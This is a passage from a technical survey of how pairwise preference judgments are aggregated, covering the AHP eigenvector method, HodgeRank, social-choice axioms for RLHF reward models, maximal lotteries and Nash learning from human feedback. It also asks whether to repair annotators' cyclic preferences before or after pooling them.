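for every item i, with the same number λ throughout. In matrix terms, the priorities are the eigenvector that belongs to the largest eigenvalue, λ. An item thus gains more from a high ratio against an opponent with a high priority. If the matrix is consistent, λ equals n and the priorities reproduce every ratio.

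With three items, the eigenvector method always gives the same priorities as the geometric mean, so repairing before or after pooling still gives the same result. With four or more, the results can differ, because the method adds ratios while pooling multiplies them. *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method* (Csató, 2022) gives an example with two experts who hold exactly opposite opinions about four items. The first considers S as good as T and as good as U, but T twice as good as U. She also considers S and U each nine times as good as V, and T five times as good as V. The averaged ratios are all 1, so averaging the experts' judgments gives each item 25%. But the eigenvector method puts T above S for both experts, by 35.0% to 32.4% for the first and 9.05% to 8.86% for the second, so averaging their priorities also puts T above S.

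The size of this disagreement depends on the type of average. The geometric means of the two experts' priorities are nearly equal, between 24.2% and 25.4%. With arithmetic means, V gets 38%, even though the experts' opinions cancel out.

The disagreement arises because reversing all of an expert's judgments doesn't always reverse the eigenvector ranking. Csató (2017), in *Eigenvector Method and rank reversal in group decision making revisited*, proves that any method with this flaw can overturn a unanimous ranking if its results don't depend on the items' names. If the method ranks T above S both for one expert and for a second whose judgments are exactly reversed, averaging their judgments makes every ratio 1, so the method must declare a tie. The first expert in the example is only mildly inconsistent and would pass Saaty's usual test, so screening experts for consistency wouldn't prevent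 the problem.

Bozóki and Csató also give a five-item example in which the group's first choice changes. Both experts rank item 1 first, with 23.1% against 22.4% for item 2, but the matrix of their averaged judgments ranks item 2 first, with 23.1% against 22.7% for item 1. These are near-ties, and the geometric-mean method ties the two items in all three matrices. Bozóki and Csató say that nobody has yet studied how often such reversals happen, so the examples show that the order of the steps can matter, but not that it usually does.

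### The dispute over the Pareto principle

The five-item example violates the Pareto principle, under which a group should prefer one option to another if every member does. Ramanathan and Ganesh raised this objection to averaging judgments in 1994. They recommended a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' priorities instead, because if every expert gives one option a higher priority than another, its mean priority is higher too.

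Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, illustrated the objection with a simpler case. Three people compare two options on three equally important criteria. On the first criterion, two people consider option 2 twice as good, but the third considers option 1 ninety-nine times as good. By the geometric mean, option 1 is about 2.9 times as good. The judgments on the second criterion are similar, but a different person is the outlier. On the third, everyone considers option 2 nine times as good. Each person prefers option 2 overall, but option 1 ranks higher when their judgments are averaged.

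Nobody in this example is inconsistent, since two options can't form a cycle. The reversal comes from averaging ratios within each criterion and then adding priorities across criteria. Switching to the geometric-mean method wouldn't prevent it, because the proof that the two orders agree covers only a single criterion. The example is therefore a weak argument about repairing annotators' cycles, at least when annotators give one overall judgment per pair.

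Forman and Peniwati accepted that the violation was real but denied that it always mattered. They argued that if people put aside their own preferences for the good of an organisation, the group acts as a new individual. Its members' separate priorities and the Pareto principle are then irrelevant, so the group should average judgments. If people act in their own right with different values, the group should average their priorities, and either kind of mean will satisfy the principle. Forman and Peniwati also reported Saaty's advice to average priorities for experts and judgments for novices.

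The standard reward model treats annotators as interchangeable, so it resembles a group acting as one. But with one criterion, complete comparisons and geometric means throughout, the choice to treat the group as one affects only how people interpret the result.

### Consistency after averaging

Averaging judgments can also make a group more consistent than its members. A consistent expert's ratios multiply to 1 around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. In the example above, the first expert's ratios multiply to 64, the second's to 1 and the averaged ratios to 8. The product of the averaged ratios is always the geometric mean of the experts' products, so consistent experts have a consistent average, however strongly they disagree. Condorcet's paradox therefore can't arise among them if the group averages their ratios instead of counting majorities.

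Saaty measured inconsistency with the index (λ − n)/(n − 1), which is zero for a consistent matrix and positive otherwise. Analysts divide this index by its average for random matrices and usually accept results below 0.1. In 2000, Xu claimed to have proved that the index of an averaged matrix can't exceed the highest index among the experts' matrices. Lin and colleagues showed in 2008 that the proof was inadequate, and Liu and colleagues supplied a valid one in 2012. Others then pointed out that Elsner and colleagues had already solved a more general problem in 1988.

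Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2018), in *Boundary properties of the inconsistency of pairwise comparisons in group decisions*, proved that the group's Saaty index also can't exceed the weighted average of the experts' indices. They compared nine measures of inconsistency and found that the group can't be more inconsistent than its least consistent member on five of them, including Saaty's, but can be on the other four.

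One of those four, Barzilai's relative error, is the share of the squared log-ratios that the fitted priorities do not explain. In Brunelli and Fedrizzi's example, the first expert considers A four times as good as B and treats the other pairs as equal. The second considers A twice as good as B, B seven times as good as C, and A equal to C. Their relative errors are 0.33 and 0.54, but that of their averaged matrix is 0.67. Averaging partly cancels the consistent parts of their judgments but not the inconsistencies, which run in the same direction around the loop.

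There is no matching lower limit. If one expert considers A nine times as good as B, B nine times as good as C and C nine times as good as A, and another holds the opposite cycle, every averaged ratio is 1. The result is perfectly consistent even though both experts contradict themselves. Brunelli and Fedrizzi therefore warn against using the consistency of a group's averaged matrix to judge the reliability of its members, and the same caution applies to pooled annotations.

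### Splitting comparisons into consistent and cyclic parts

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, extended least-squares scoring to incomplete data, in a method now known as HodgeRank. Let y_ij be the strength of an annotator's preference for i over j, with y_ji = −y_ij. For ratio judgments, y_ij can be the logarithm to base 2, so that each doubling counts as one point. The first expert in the table then prefers A to B by 3 points, B to C by 2 and C to A by 1. HodgeRank splits these numbers into two parts:

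(3, 2, 1) = (1, 0, −1) + (2, 2, 2).

The first part is consistent and comes from scoring A one point above both B and C. The second is a pure cycle, in which each response is preferred to the next by the same margin. Like a cycle in the Bradley-Terry fit, it gives no response a higher score than another.

The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that their products, 1×2 + 0×2 + (−1)×2, sum to zero. Their squared sizes therefore add up to 2 + 12 = 14, and the cycle accounts for 86% of that total. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Here, its large size indicates that the scores explain little of what the expert said.

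With more responses, the cyclic part splits again, into cycles among three responses and longer loops that can't be found in any set of three. An annotator who compares only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A may contradict herself without completing any triangle, so a repair that checks only sets of three would miss the contradiction. *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs* (Lim, 2015) shows that the whole decomposition requires only linear algebra. The scores come from an ordinary least-squares fit, which avoids the NP-hard search for a Kemeny ranking.

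Finding the consistent part is a linear projection, so if every annotator has judged every pair, a developer gets the same result by projecting each annotator's comparisons and then averaging them, or by averaging first and then projecting. In that case, a response's score is its average strength of preference over all the responses, including a zero for itself. Jiang and colleagues identify this score with the Borda count.

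### When annotators judge different pairs

Suppose the second expert in the table had skipped the comparison between A and C. Her other two ratios still imply that A is eight times as good as C, so her priorities remain 8 : 4 : 1, and the average of the two experts' priorities remains 4 : 2 : 1. But if the developer pools the five comparisons the experts made and fits scores to them, A scores 1.5 points above C and B scores 0.75 above C, which gives priorities of about 2.8 : 1.7 : 1.

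Averaging the priorities treats the second expert's implied view of A and C as if she had compared them directly. Pooling counts only the first expert's answer for that pair, which was that C is better.

Repairing the first expert's comparisons before pooling does not change the pooled fit if the repaired comparisons cover the same pairs with the same weights. Her repaired preferences are 1 point for A over B, 0 for B over C and 1 for A over C. Pooling these with the second expert's two comparisons again puts A 1.5 points above C and B 0.75 points above C.

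The general reason is the least-squares counterpart of the earlier result about win totals. Jiang and colleagues' equations require the fitted scores to satisfy

Σ n_ij (s_i − s_j) = Σ n_ij ȳ_ij

for every response i, where the sums run over the other responses, n_ij counts the comparisons of i with j, and ȳ_ij is their average strength. An annotator's own fit satisfies the same equation, so replacing her answers with her fitted gaps doesn't change either side.

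Averaging scores and pooling comparisons can also produce different rankings, even if no annotator contradicts herself. Suppose one annotator prefers A to C by 2 points and C to B by 1, while another prefers B to A by 2 and B to C by 2. Relative to C, the average of their scores is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. A least-squares fit to the four pooled comparisons gives 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B. Neither annotator's answers contain a cycle, so the whole difference comes from the pairs that each annotator didn't judge.

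A repair changes the pair counts if it fits scores to each annotator and then generates comparisons for every pair, including pairs the annotator never saw. With equal weight on every pair, such a repair is equivalent to averaging the annotators' scores.

Kułakowski and Szybowski (2024), in *My part is bigger than yours*, list easy handling of incomplete data as an advantage of averaging priorities. But an annotator has a full set of priorities only if her comparisons connect all the responses. If she compared only A with B, she has no priority for C. Pooling the comparisons can still work, because another annotator may have compared B with C. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* (2026) pools them by fitting one regression to the comparisons of several experts, giving more weight to those whose judgments vary less.

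Pooled data can cover almost every pair of alternatives even when each person has rated only a few. In the Netflix data that Jiang and colleagues analysed, more than 99% of the possible ratings were missing, but more than 99.78% of film pairs had at least one viewer who had rated both. RLHF annotators also tend to see only a few of the alternatives, so pooling their comparisons is usually more practical than averaging individual scores.

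### What carries over to yes-or-no comparisons

Annotators usually say only which response is better. A developer can still use least squares by coding each answer as +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the other. The projection is still linear, so the results above on the order of repair and pooling still hold, including the role of missing pairs.

But HodgeRank can find a cyclic part in preferences that contain no cycle. An annotator who ranks A, B, C has a strength of 1 for all three of her preferences, whereas consistent scores would require the preference for A over C to be the sum of the other two. The least-squares fit changes her preferences to 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 4/3 for A over C, and the difference between her original preferences and the fitted ones is the cyclic part.

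Condorcet's paradox arises again here because the cyclic parts of his three rankings all run the same way round the loop, while their consistent parts cancel. If a developer replaces each ranking with its least-squares fit before pooling, the pooled strengths are all zero and the majority cycle disappears. A hard repair before pooling would leave the cycle in place, but the final scores are equal either way.

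A fitted strength of 4/3 corresponds to a 117% chance of preferring A to C, which is impossible. The fitted values preserve the win totals, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on them would give the same rewards as before. But if the developer cuts the impossible values back to 100%, the annotator contributes 1.83 wins for A instead of 2, and the repair can change the rewards.

The eigenvector method has a further problem with yes-or-no answers, because its ranking can depend on the ratio chosen to represent a win. Bozóki and Csató discuss a six-player chess tournament in which one player won a single game and three others won two each. If a win counts as a ratio above about 3.5, the eigenvector method ranks the player with one win above those three, because that win came against one of the two strongest players. The geometric-mean method ranks players by their number of wins, whatever the ratio.

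The agreement between averaging scores and pooling comparisons doesn't extend to Bradley-Terry scores, even with complete data. Suppose two annotators each compare A with B many times, and one chooses A 90% of the time and the other 50%. Their individual score gaps are 2.20 and 0, which average 1.10. Pooling equal numbers of their answers gives A 70% of the wins and a gap of 0.85. Pooling their fitted probabilities instead of their answers also gives 0.85, as the win-total result implies. An annotator who answers just once has no finite gap to average.

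Linearity also fails for hard repairs. Jiang and colleagues show that Kemeny's rule solves the same kind of least-squares problem, except that the fitted values must be +1 or −1 and consistent with a ranking. The average of two rankings usually isn't a ranking, so the result can depend on whether averaging or repairing comes first.

Jiang and colleagues suggest minimising absolute differences instead of squared ones for data with outliers, but this repair isn't linear either. The first expert's three preferences add up to 6 points round the loop, and a repair must remove all 6. The total absolute change is the same whether the 6 points are taken from one comparison or spread over all three, so the repair needs a tie-breaking rule, as a hard repair does for a lone cycle.

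## Social choice results on cyclic voters

Social choice theory studies how to combine individuals' preferences into a group decision. Here, the annotators are the voters and the responses are the candidates. Most social choice results applied to reward learning assume that each voter has a consistent ranking. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*: "Individuals cannot have cyclic preferences". They reason that nobody could align a model with even one person who had such preferences, let alone a group. These results apply when each annotator's cycles are repaired before pooling, or when annotators gave rankings in the first place.

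Repairing each annotator's preferences before pooling them doesn't guarantee that the pooled majorities will be transitive. In Condorcet's example, three annotators are each consistent, but their majorities form a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied, a reward model can agree with every pooled majority if and only if those majorities contain no cycle.

### How likely pooled cycles are

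Liu and colleagues estimate how often this happens by drawing each annotator's ranking at random. If all rankings are equally likely and there are at least three annotators, the chance of a pooled cycle among n responses is at least

1 − c₁ e^(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but the theorem holds for any fixed number of annotators from three upwards. In the smallest case the size of the pool makes little difference. With three responses, 12 of the 216 ways to give three people a ranking produce a cycle, or 5.6%, and in a very large pool the figure is 8.8%.

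In a second theorem, some responses can be more popular than others. Each annotator picks her favourite with a probability proportional to each response's weight, then picks her second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. Pooled cycles still become almost certain as responses are added, as long as the weights stay within fixed bounds. Neither theorem is much use to a developer for a prompt with four to nine responses. They matter more for the language model, which can produce far more responses than anyone will ever compare.

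The same mathematics gives a rough estimate of how much repairing before pooling helps. In 1973, Blin studied a model in which every answer is a coin toss, so individual voters can be cyclic. With three responses and an odd number of annotators, the pooled majorities are also coin tosses, and they form a cycle 25% of the time. Flipping one randomly chosen answer in each individual cycle gives every annotator a uniformly random ranking, which reduces the chance of a pooled cycle to between 5.6% and 8.8%. With many responses, this benefit vanishes, because the repaired rankings are still uniformly random if the repair treats all responses alike, and Liu and colleagues' theorem then applies to them. Real annotators agree far more often than this model assumes, so these figures are best read as a worst case.

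### Repair can create a pooled cycle

Repairing preferences before pooling them can even produce a cycle that wasn't in the pool of unrepaired preferences. Suppose two annotators rank A, B, C, one ranks B, C, A, and one ranks C, A, B. A fifth has cyclic preferences, preferring B to A, C to B and A to C. A developer repairs the cycle by reversing her preference for A over C, so that she ranks C, B, A.

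| Fifth annotator | A against B | B against C | A against C | Wins for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 3–2 | 3–2 | 3–2 | 6, 5, 4 |
| "A over C" flipped | 3–2 | 3–2 | 2–3 | 5, 5, 5 |

Before the repair, the majorities rank A first, B second and C third, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives neighbouring items rewards about 0.27 apart. After it, every annotator is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle and all three rewards are equal. Flipping either of the cyclic annotator's other two answers would have kept the majorities transitive, so the damage depends on the tie-breaking rule that chooses which answer to flip.

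Individual cycles can also cancel when pooled. Suppose five annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, five hold the opposite cycle, and one ranks A, B, C. The two groups of five tie on every pair, and the eleventh annotator breaks each tie. The majorities therefore rank A, B, C, leaving no cycle to repair after pooling, although ten of the eleven annotators have cyclic preferences.

### Unanimity

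Unanimity, also called the Pareto principle, is the principle that a group should follow any preference all its members share. With cyclic annotators this can be impossible. If all of them prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then every ranking overrules at least one unanimous comparison, and equal scores fail to respect any of the three. A developer who repairs first by flipping everyone's "C over A" will get rewards that satisfy unanimity on the repaired data, but only because the repair removed a preference that was as unanimous as the other two.

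A whole pool sharing one cycle is an extreme case, but aggregation can also violate a unanimous preference that a ranking could have respected. *Approval Voting with Intransitive Preferences* (Yang, 2017) gives an example with a single voter. She prefers A to B, B to both C and D, C to D, and both C and D to A. A has one win and B has two, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A even though the only voter prefers A to B.

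With unrestricted scores and equal pair counts, Bradley-Terry satisfies unanimity if the annotators are consistent, as Halpern and colleagues note. If they all rank A above B, each of them also prefers A to everything below B, so A gets more wins than B from every annotator. That argument fails for Yang's voter, who prefers A to B but not to the responses that B beats. Repairing her answers doesn't help, because the repair with the fewest changes flips "A over B", the one comparison that all her cycles share, and ranks the responses B, C, D, A.

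Repairing first and pooling first can give different results when different annotators' cycles run through different responses. Suppose three annotators judge A, B and six other responses. Each has the same pattern as Yang's voter, but with a different pair of the six in the roles of C and D, and each puts the remaining four last. Repairing first flips "A over B" for all three annotators, so they unanimously prefer B to A when pooled. Pooling first keeps A over B, because A beats each of the six by two votes to one and so can't be part of a pooled cycle.

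How much the order of repair and pooling matters depends on how the developer fits the reward model. A Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A even without a repair, by 18 wins to 15, and repairing before pooling widens the gap. If the developer fits the rewards to majority labels instead, A ranks highest when pooling comes before repair, and B ranks highest when repair comes before pooling.

A developer who pools first can also protect unanimous comparisons. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a method that deletes enough majority comparisons to break every pooled cycle but never deletes a unanimous one. This always works when each annotator gives a ranking, as the paper assumes, because unanimous comparisons all agree with any one annotator's ranking and so can't form a cycle. If annotators may be cyclic, unanimous comparisons can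 form a cycle, and the method can't break it without deleting one of them.

### Majorities and merged datasets

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, define a second condition, pairwise majority consistency, which requires a rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. Bradley-Terry violates this even when all annotators are consistent. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' example of five people ranking colours, red gets the highest reward although a majority prefers blue. Neither the individual rankings nor the majority preferences contain a cycle, so repairing cycles before or after pooling changes nothing.

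Majority labels fix this. Nasipuri and colleagues describe a method by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that weights the Bradley-Terry loss by which side has the majority. It reproduces the Copeland rule and satisfies both unanimity and majority consistency if the reward model can give each response any score. The unanimity guarantee again requires consistent annotators. When Yang's voter is the only annotator, her preferences are the majority preferences, and the Copeland rule also ranks B above A even though she prefers A.

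According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues also found that standard RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency if a single annotator labels each comparison. When every pair of responses gets exactly one label, this holds because a response's win total is the number of opponents it beat, which is its Copeland score. But the "majority" on each pair is one person, so the result guarantees agreement with the labels, not with what most people would have said. There is also little to repair before pooling, unless the same annotator happens to label several pairs.

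A third condition, separability, requires that if two datasets each lead to a higher reward for A than for B, the merged dataset does too. Bradley-Terry satisfies it when every pair has equally many comparisons, because win totals add when datasets are merged. Repairing first by flipping or smoothing preserves separability, since each annotator's repair depends only on that annotator's answers.

Pooling votes before repairing cycles can reverse a ranking that both groups share. Suppose one group of seven prefers B to A by a margin of 3, A to C by 5 and C to B by 5. Kemeny's rule breaks this cycle by overturning the weakest majority, which gives the ranking A, C, B. A second group of seven prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 7 and A to C by 1, so it ranks A, B, C. Both groups rank A above B, but their combined votes prefer B to A by 2, A to C by 6 and B to C by 2. These majorities contain no cycle,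 and B comes first. The order changes because repairing the first group's cycle overturned its majority for B over A, while pooling the raw votes still counts that majority.

Unequal pair counts can violate separability even without any repair. Suppose nobody compares A with B directly. In one dataset, A beats C in 9 of 10 comparisons and B beats C in 80 of 100. In another, A beats C in 30 of 100 and B beats C in 2 of 10. A gets a higher reward than B in each dataset, but B gets the higher reward when the datasets are merged, because B has then won 82 of 110 comparisons with C and A has won 39 of 110. Repairs that delete comparisons can produce such an imbalance, which is a reason to prefer repairs that flip comparisons or turn them into ties.

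Ge and colleagues report that Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia showed in 2020 that Bradley-Terry with unrestricted scores satisfies unanimity but violates majority consistency, using examples that relied on comparing some pairs more often than others. Ge and colleagues showed that linear reward models violate majority consistency even when all pairs are compared equally often.

### When responses share weights

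A real reward model's scores can't be set independently, because the same weights are used to compute all of them. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, in which each response has a fixed list of features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. They prove that fitting such a model with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad family of convex losses, can violate both unanimity and majority consistency.

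The example starts with three responses whose two features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Some annotators value both features equally, and the rest care only that the first feature is low, so the two groups rank the responses in opposite orders. With the right mix of annotators, the best-fitting reward depends on the first feature alone. The next step is to add a near-copy of the last response, at (−0.01, 0.02) for instance. Both groups slightly prefer the copy, one for its higher second feature and the other for its lower first feature, but the reward is higher for the original. The best-fitting reward can contradict this unanimous preference because the two responses are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. The full proof makes such copies of all three responses.

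All the annotators in this example are consistent, so repairing their preferences first would change nothing. Ge and colleagues also prove that no rule for linear rewards can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the majority's preference on each pair. Pooling first therefore can't guarantee unanimity if it reduces the votes to majorities, repairs those and fits a linear reward. Their rule, Leximax Copeland, fills the ranking from the top in order of majorities won, skipping any response that a linear reward couldn't place there without violating unanimity. It satisfies both conditions, provided that a linear reward could represent each annotator's ranking.

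A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They explain that disagreement among annotators keeps the weights from growing, so the fit uses its limited weights on the comparisons that affect the loss most. These tend to be between very different responses or along directions in feature space that come up often.

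Hollender and Kraiczy respond by changing the data. If the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length, a linear reward satisfies unanimity under suitable assumptions, even on pairs that nobody compared, but it can still violate majority consistency. They offer this result as a reason to study how developers select and reweight comparisons, but they don't test a reweighting scheme on real data. Deleting comparisons to repair cycles is also a form of reweighting, so a repair that removes many comparisons in one region of feature space can shift the reward for responses that were never part of a cycle.

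Nasipuri and colleagues leave the comparisons unchanged and let each response's reward deviate from the linear formula, then find the smallest total deviation that satisfies the conditions. Because these deviations don't help with new responses, they also developed a version that penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset with separate labels for each annotator, the linear reward from this version had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

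### Rules that accept cyclic voters

A few theories allow voters to have cyclic preferences. One treats such a voter as a committee of criteria. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) gives each item several independent scores, and the item that wins on most of them wins the comparison. Three scores are enough to reproduce any set of pairwise probabilities among three items, including strong cycles. On this view, an individual's cycle is a Condorcet paradox among her own criteria, and repairing before pooling settles the vote among each annotator's criteria before combining preferences across annotators.

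In *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences*, Heitzig argues that voters with several criteria should be free to leave pairs undecided, and that being undecided differs from finding two options equally good. He sees no difficulty in also allowing cycles, as long as the rule uses only counts of how many people hold each view on each pair. He warns only that principles like unanimity then need care, as the shared cycle illustrates.

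Heitzig's rules accept an option if, for every rival that a majority prefers to it, a chain of majorities leads from the option back to that rival, each at least as strong as the majority for the rival. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. A is acceptable because the majorities for A over B and for B over C are both larger than the majority for C over A. B is not acceptable, because its only chain back to A includes the 5-to-4 majority for C over A, which is weaker than the 7-to-2 majority for A over B. C fails in the same way, so A is the only acceptable option. Kemeny's rule also ranks A first here, but it has to overturn a majority to do so and may be very slow with many options. Heitzig's rules change no votes and run in polynomial time, but they return a set of acceptable options rather than the scores that reinforcement learning needs.

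Yang's voting systems are closer to repairing preferences before pooling them. Each voter submits all her pairwise preferences, a fixed procedure works out which candidates she implicitly approves, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. One such procedure is the top cycle, which selects the smallest set of candidates who all beat everyone outside it. A voter whose preferences form a single three-candidate cycle therefore approves all three. Yang contrasts this with first combining the voters' preferences into majority preferences and then applying the procedure once, which corresponds to pooling first.

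Because each voter's approvals depend only on her own answers, each candidate's approval totals add up when two electorates merge. Yang proves that a candidate who wins in both therefore wins in the combined electorate, whichever procedure determines the approvals. With the top cycle, the system also satisfies a weak form of unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, B can't win unless A wins too. If every voter has the same cycle among three candidates, all three tie. Yang's one-voter example shows that the Copeland procedure fails even this weak form of unanimity.

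The top cycle has a serious drawback for annotation. A consistent voter's top cycle contains only her first choice, so the system ignores the rest of her ranking. If three people rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A and two rank C, B, A, then A wins with three approvals, although majorities prefer B to A and B to C. A voter who prefers no single candidate to all the others approves at least three. Soft repair discards much less of what voters report.

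### Maximal lotteries

The most general result about cyclic voters builds on Arrow's 1951 theorem. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule except a dictatorship can combine rankings into a group ranking while satisfying both unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence means that the group's preference between A and B depends only on its members' preferences between A and B.

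Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, avoid this conclusion by dropping transitivity for both the members and the group, and by letting the group choose a lottery over the options. Members may have any preferences over the options, including cyclic ones, and they prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to produce the option they like better. Brandl and Brandt prove that exactly one rule then satisfies Arrow's conditions and treats all members equally. This rule adds up the majority margins, and its best outcome is a maximal lottery, one that no other lottery beats on average.

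They illustrate the rule with 100 delegates choosing among four budget proposals. The delegates prefer A to B by a margin of 40, B to C by 10 and C to A by 10, while D loses heavily to A and C. The maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each and C 2/3. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A's large win over B raises C's probability. A reward model would instead rank A first, since it wins 205 comparisons to C's 190.

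One objection to accepting cyclic preferences is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with, but less money. Brandl and Brandt reply that a person free to choose a lottery could pick her favourite and refuse every later trade.

Whether cycles are repaired before or after pooling affects maximal lotteries very differently from Bradley-Terry. Suppose 20 more delegates join, each of whom has a cycle among A, B and C and puts D last.

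| Answers of the 20 new delegates | A over B | B over C | C over A | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed into ties | 40 | 10 | 10 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 60 | 30 | 30 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| The opposite cycle | 20 | −10 | −10 | 1, 0, 0 |

The win totals are the same in all three rows, so a Bradley-Terry model would give the same rewards each time. The maximal lottery changes because it depends on the margins themselves. If the developer pools the votes before smoothing them, the lottery changes again. The smoothed votes then contain no cycles, and A gets all the probability because it has the most wins. With soft repair, the order of repair and pooling doesn't affect a Bradley-Terry reward, but it can matter when the training method can use cycles.

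### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced, brings the same idea to language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that people prefer the first. Training is a game between two language models, each trained to produce responses that the preference model favors over the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing only its own responses. Halpern and colleagues explain that for a single prompt with a finite set of responses, and without a penalty for drifting from the original model, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers add such a penalty and approach the equilibrium by having the model play against versions of itself.

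Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or penalties, the method trains a model to settle on one response exactly when a majority prefers that response to each of the others. Otherwise the model spreads its answers over at least three responses. A cycle in the pooled preferences doesn't always cause this mixing, because a fourth response may beat all three in the cycle. But in their random-ranking model, the chance that some response beats all the others shrinks as the number of responses n grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three annotators and close to 1/n with many. In the same setting, RLHF tends to collapse onto a single response if training runs to its limit.

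Halpern and colleagues also report a guarantee about average satisfaction for annotators who follow Bradley-Terry models, each with their own rewards between 0 and 1. It concerns the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average satisfaction to the trained model's. The ratio depends on η, which measures how reliably annotators choose the response they value more. For large η, the ratio is at most about η/2 for Nash learning, and no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can improve on that. For RLHF, it is at least about η and might grow as fast as η². Bradley-Terry annotators have no cycles in their underlying probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't cover cyclic annotators.

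*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that Nash learning isn't monotonic, meaning that a response can become less likely because someone ranks it higher. In the budget example, if five delegates switch to preferring A over B, A's margin over B rises from 40 to 50, but C's probability rises and A's falls from 17% to 14%. RLHF is monotonic because it follows win totals.

Both methods ignore the size of a majority when there are only two responses. If 50.1% of people prefer one response, unpenalised training gives it all the probability, and a shift of a few votes reverses the outcome. Kim and colleagues propose a method that gives each group of annotators at least some weight in proportion to its size, but they also assume that every annotator has a complete ranking.

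### Preference models with a cyclic component

Nash learning needs a preference model that can represent cycles. The obvious design reads two responses together, but ranking K responses then takes on the order of K² evaluations. The general preference model avoids this by giving each response a vector v of 2d numbers and computing the log-odds that i beats j as

s(i, j) = vᵢᵀ W vⱼ,

where W is a fixed matrix that makes s(j, i) equal to −s(i, j). The model evaluates each response only once. With d = 1 and vectors of length 1, each response is a point on a circle, and i beats j if j lies less than half a turn ahead of it. Three points spaced evenly round the circle form a cycle in which each beats the next about 70% of the time.

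The circle also shows a weakness. A fourth response can't beat all three, because they would have to lie within the same half-turn ahead of it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more dimensions make this possible for some cycles, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle that defeats the model. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward:

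s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀ W vⱼ.

A response with a high enough r beats every member of a cycle, regardless of the cyclic part. Like HodgeRank, the formula has a consistent part and a cyclic part, but here a neural network learns both from text and can apply them to new responses.

Huang and colleagues tested the models on artificial preferences in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The hybrid learned this structure faster and more accurately than a general preference model with d = 2, and the version with d = 1 failed to learn the cycle. The differences were small on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. With one base model, the hybrid scored 57.6%, the best general preference model 56.4%, and Bradley-Terry 55.9%. With a larger base model, the hybrid scored 71.0% and the other two each scored 70.1%.

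These scores are weak evidence that the hybrid captures real human cycles. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can tell good answers from bad ones, which a transitive reward can do, and the hybrid's extra parameters may improve its scores for reasons unrelated to cycles. The hybrid also doesn't cleanly separate the cyclic part from the transitive part. In theory the vectors should average to zero, so that the cyclic part carries no overall ranking, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the transitive signal.

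The order of repair matters more with models of this kind. They learn from pooled comparisons without information about who made them, so they can't distinguish one annotator's slip from a real division among consistent people. Repairing before pooling removes the individual cycles and leaves Condorcet cycles for the model to learn, whereas repairing after pooling removes both and leaves no reason to use such a model.

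## Experiments on whether people's cycles are errors

Repairing an annotator's cycle makes sense if the cycle is a mistake. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have studied whether people's cycles are mistakes, mostly by asking people to choose between gambles.

### Three explanations of one cycle

Suppose an annotator says she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She may have a fixed ranking but have made a mistake in one answer, perhaps by misreading a response. Her ranking may have changed between answers, so that each answer was right when she gave it. Or she may hold all three preferences at the same time, in which case no ranking fits them.

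If an annotator's cycle comes from a slip, a repair helps only if it finds the slip. Suppose she ranks A over B over C, and answers "A over B", "B over C" and, by mistake, "C over A". Reversing the mistaken answer restores her ranking, but reversing either of the others produces a ranking that disagrees with hers on two pairs. Reversing one of the three at random therefore leaves an average of 4/3 wrong answers, up from one. Other annotators' answers can help locate the slip if those annotators share her ranking, which is an argument for pooling first or for estimating each annotator's reliability.

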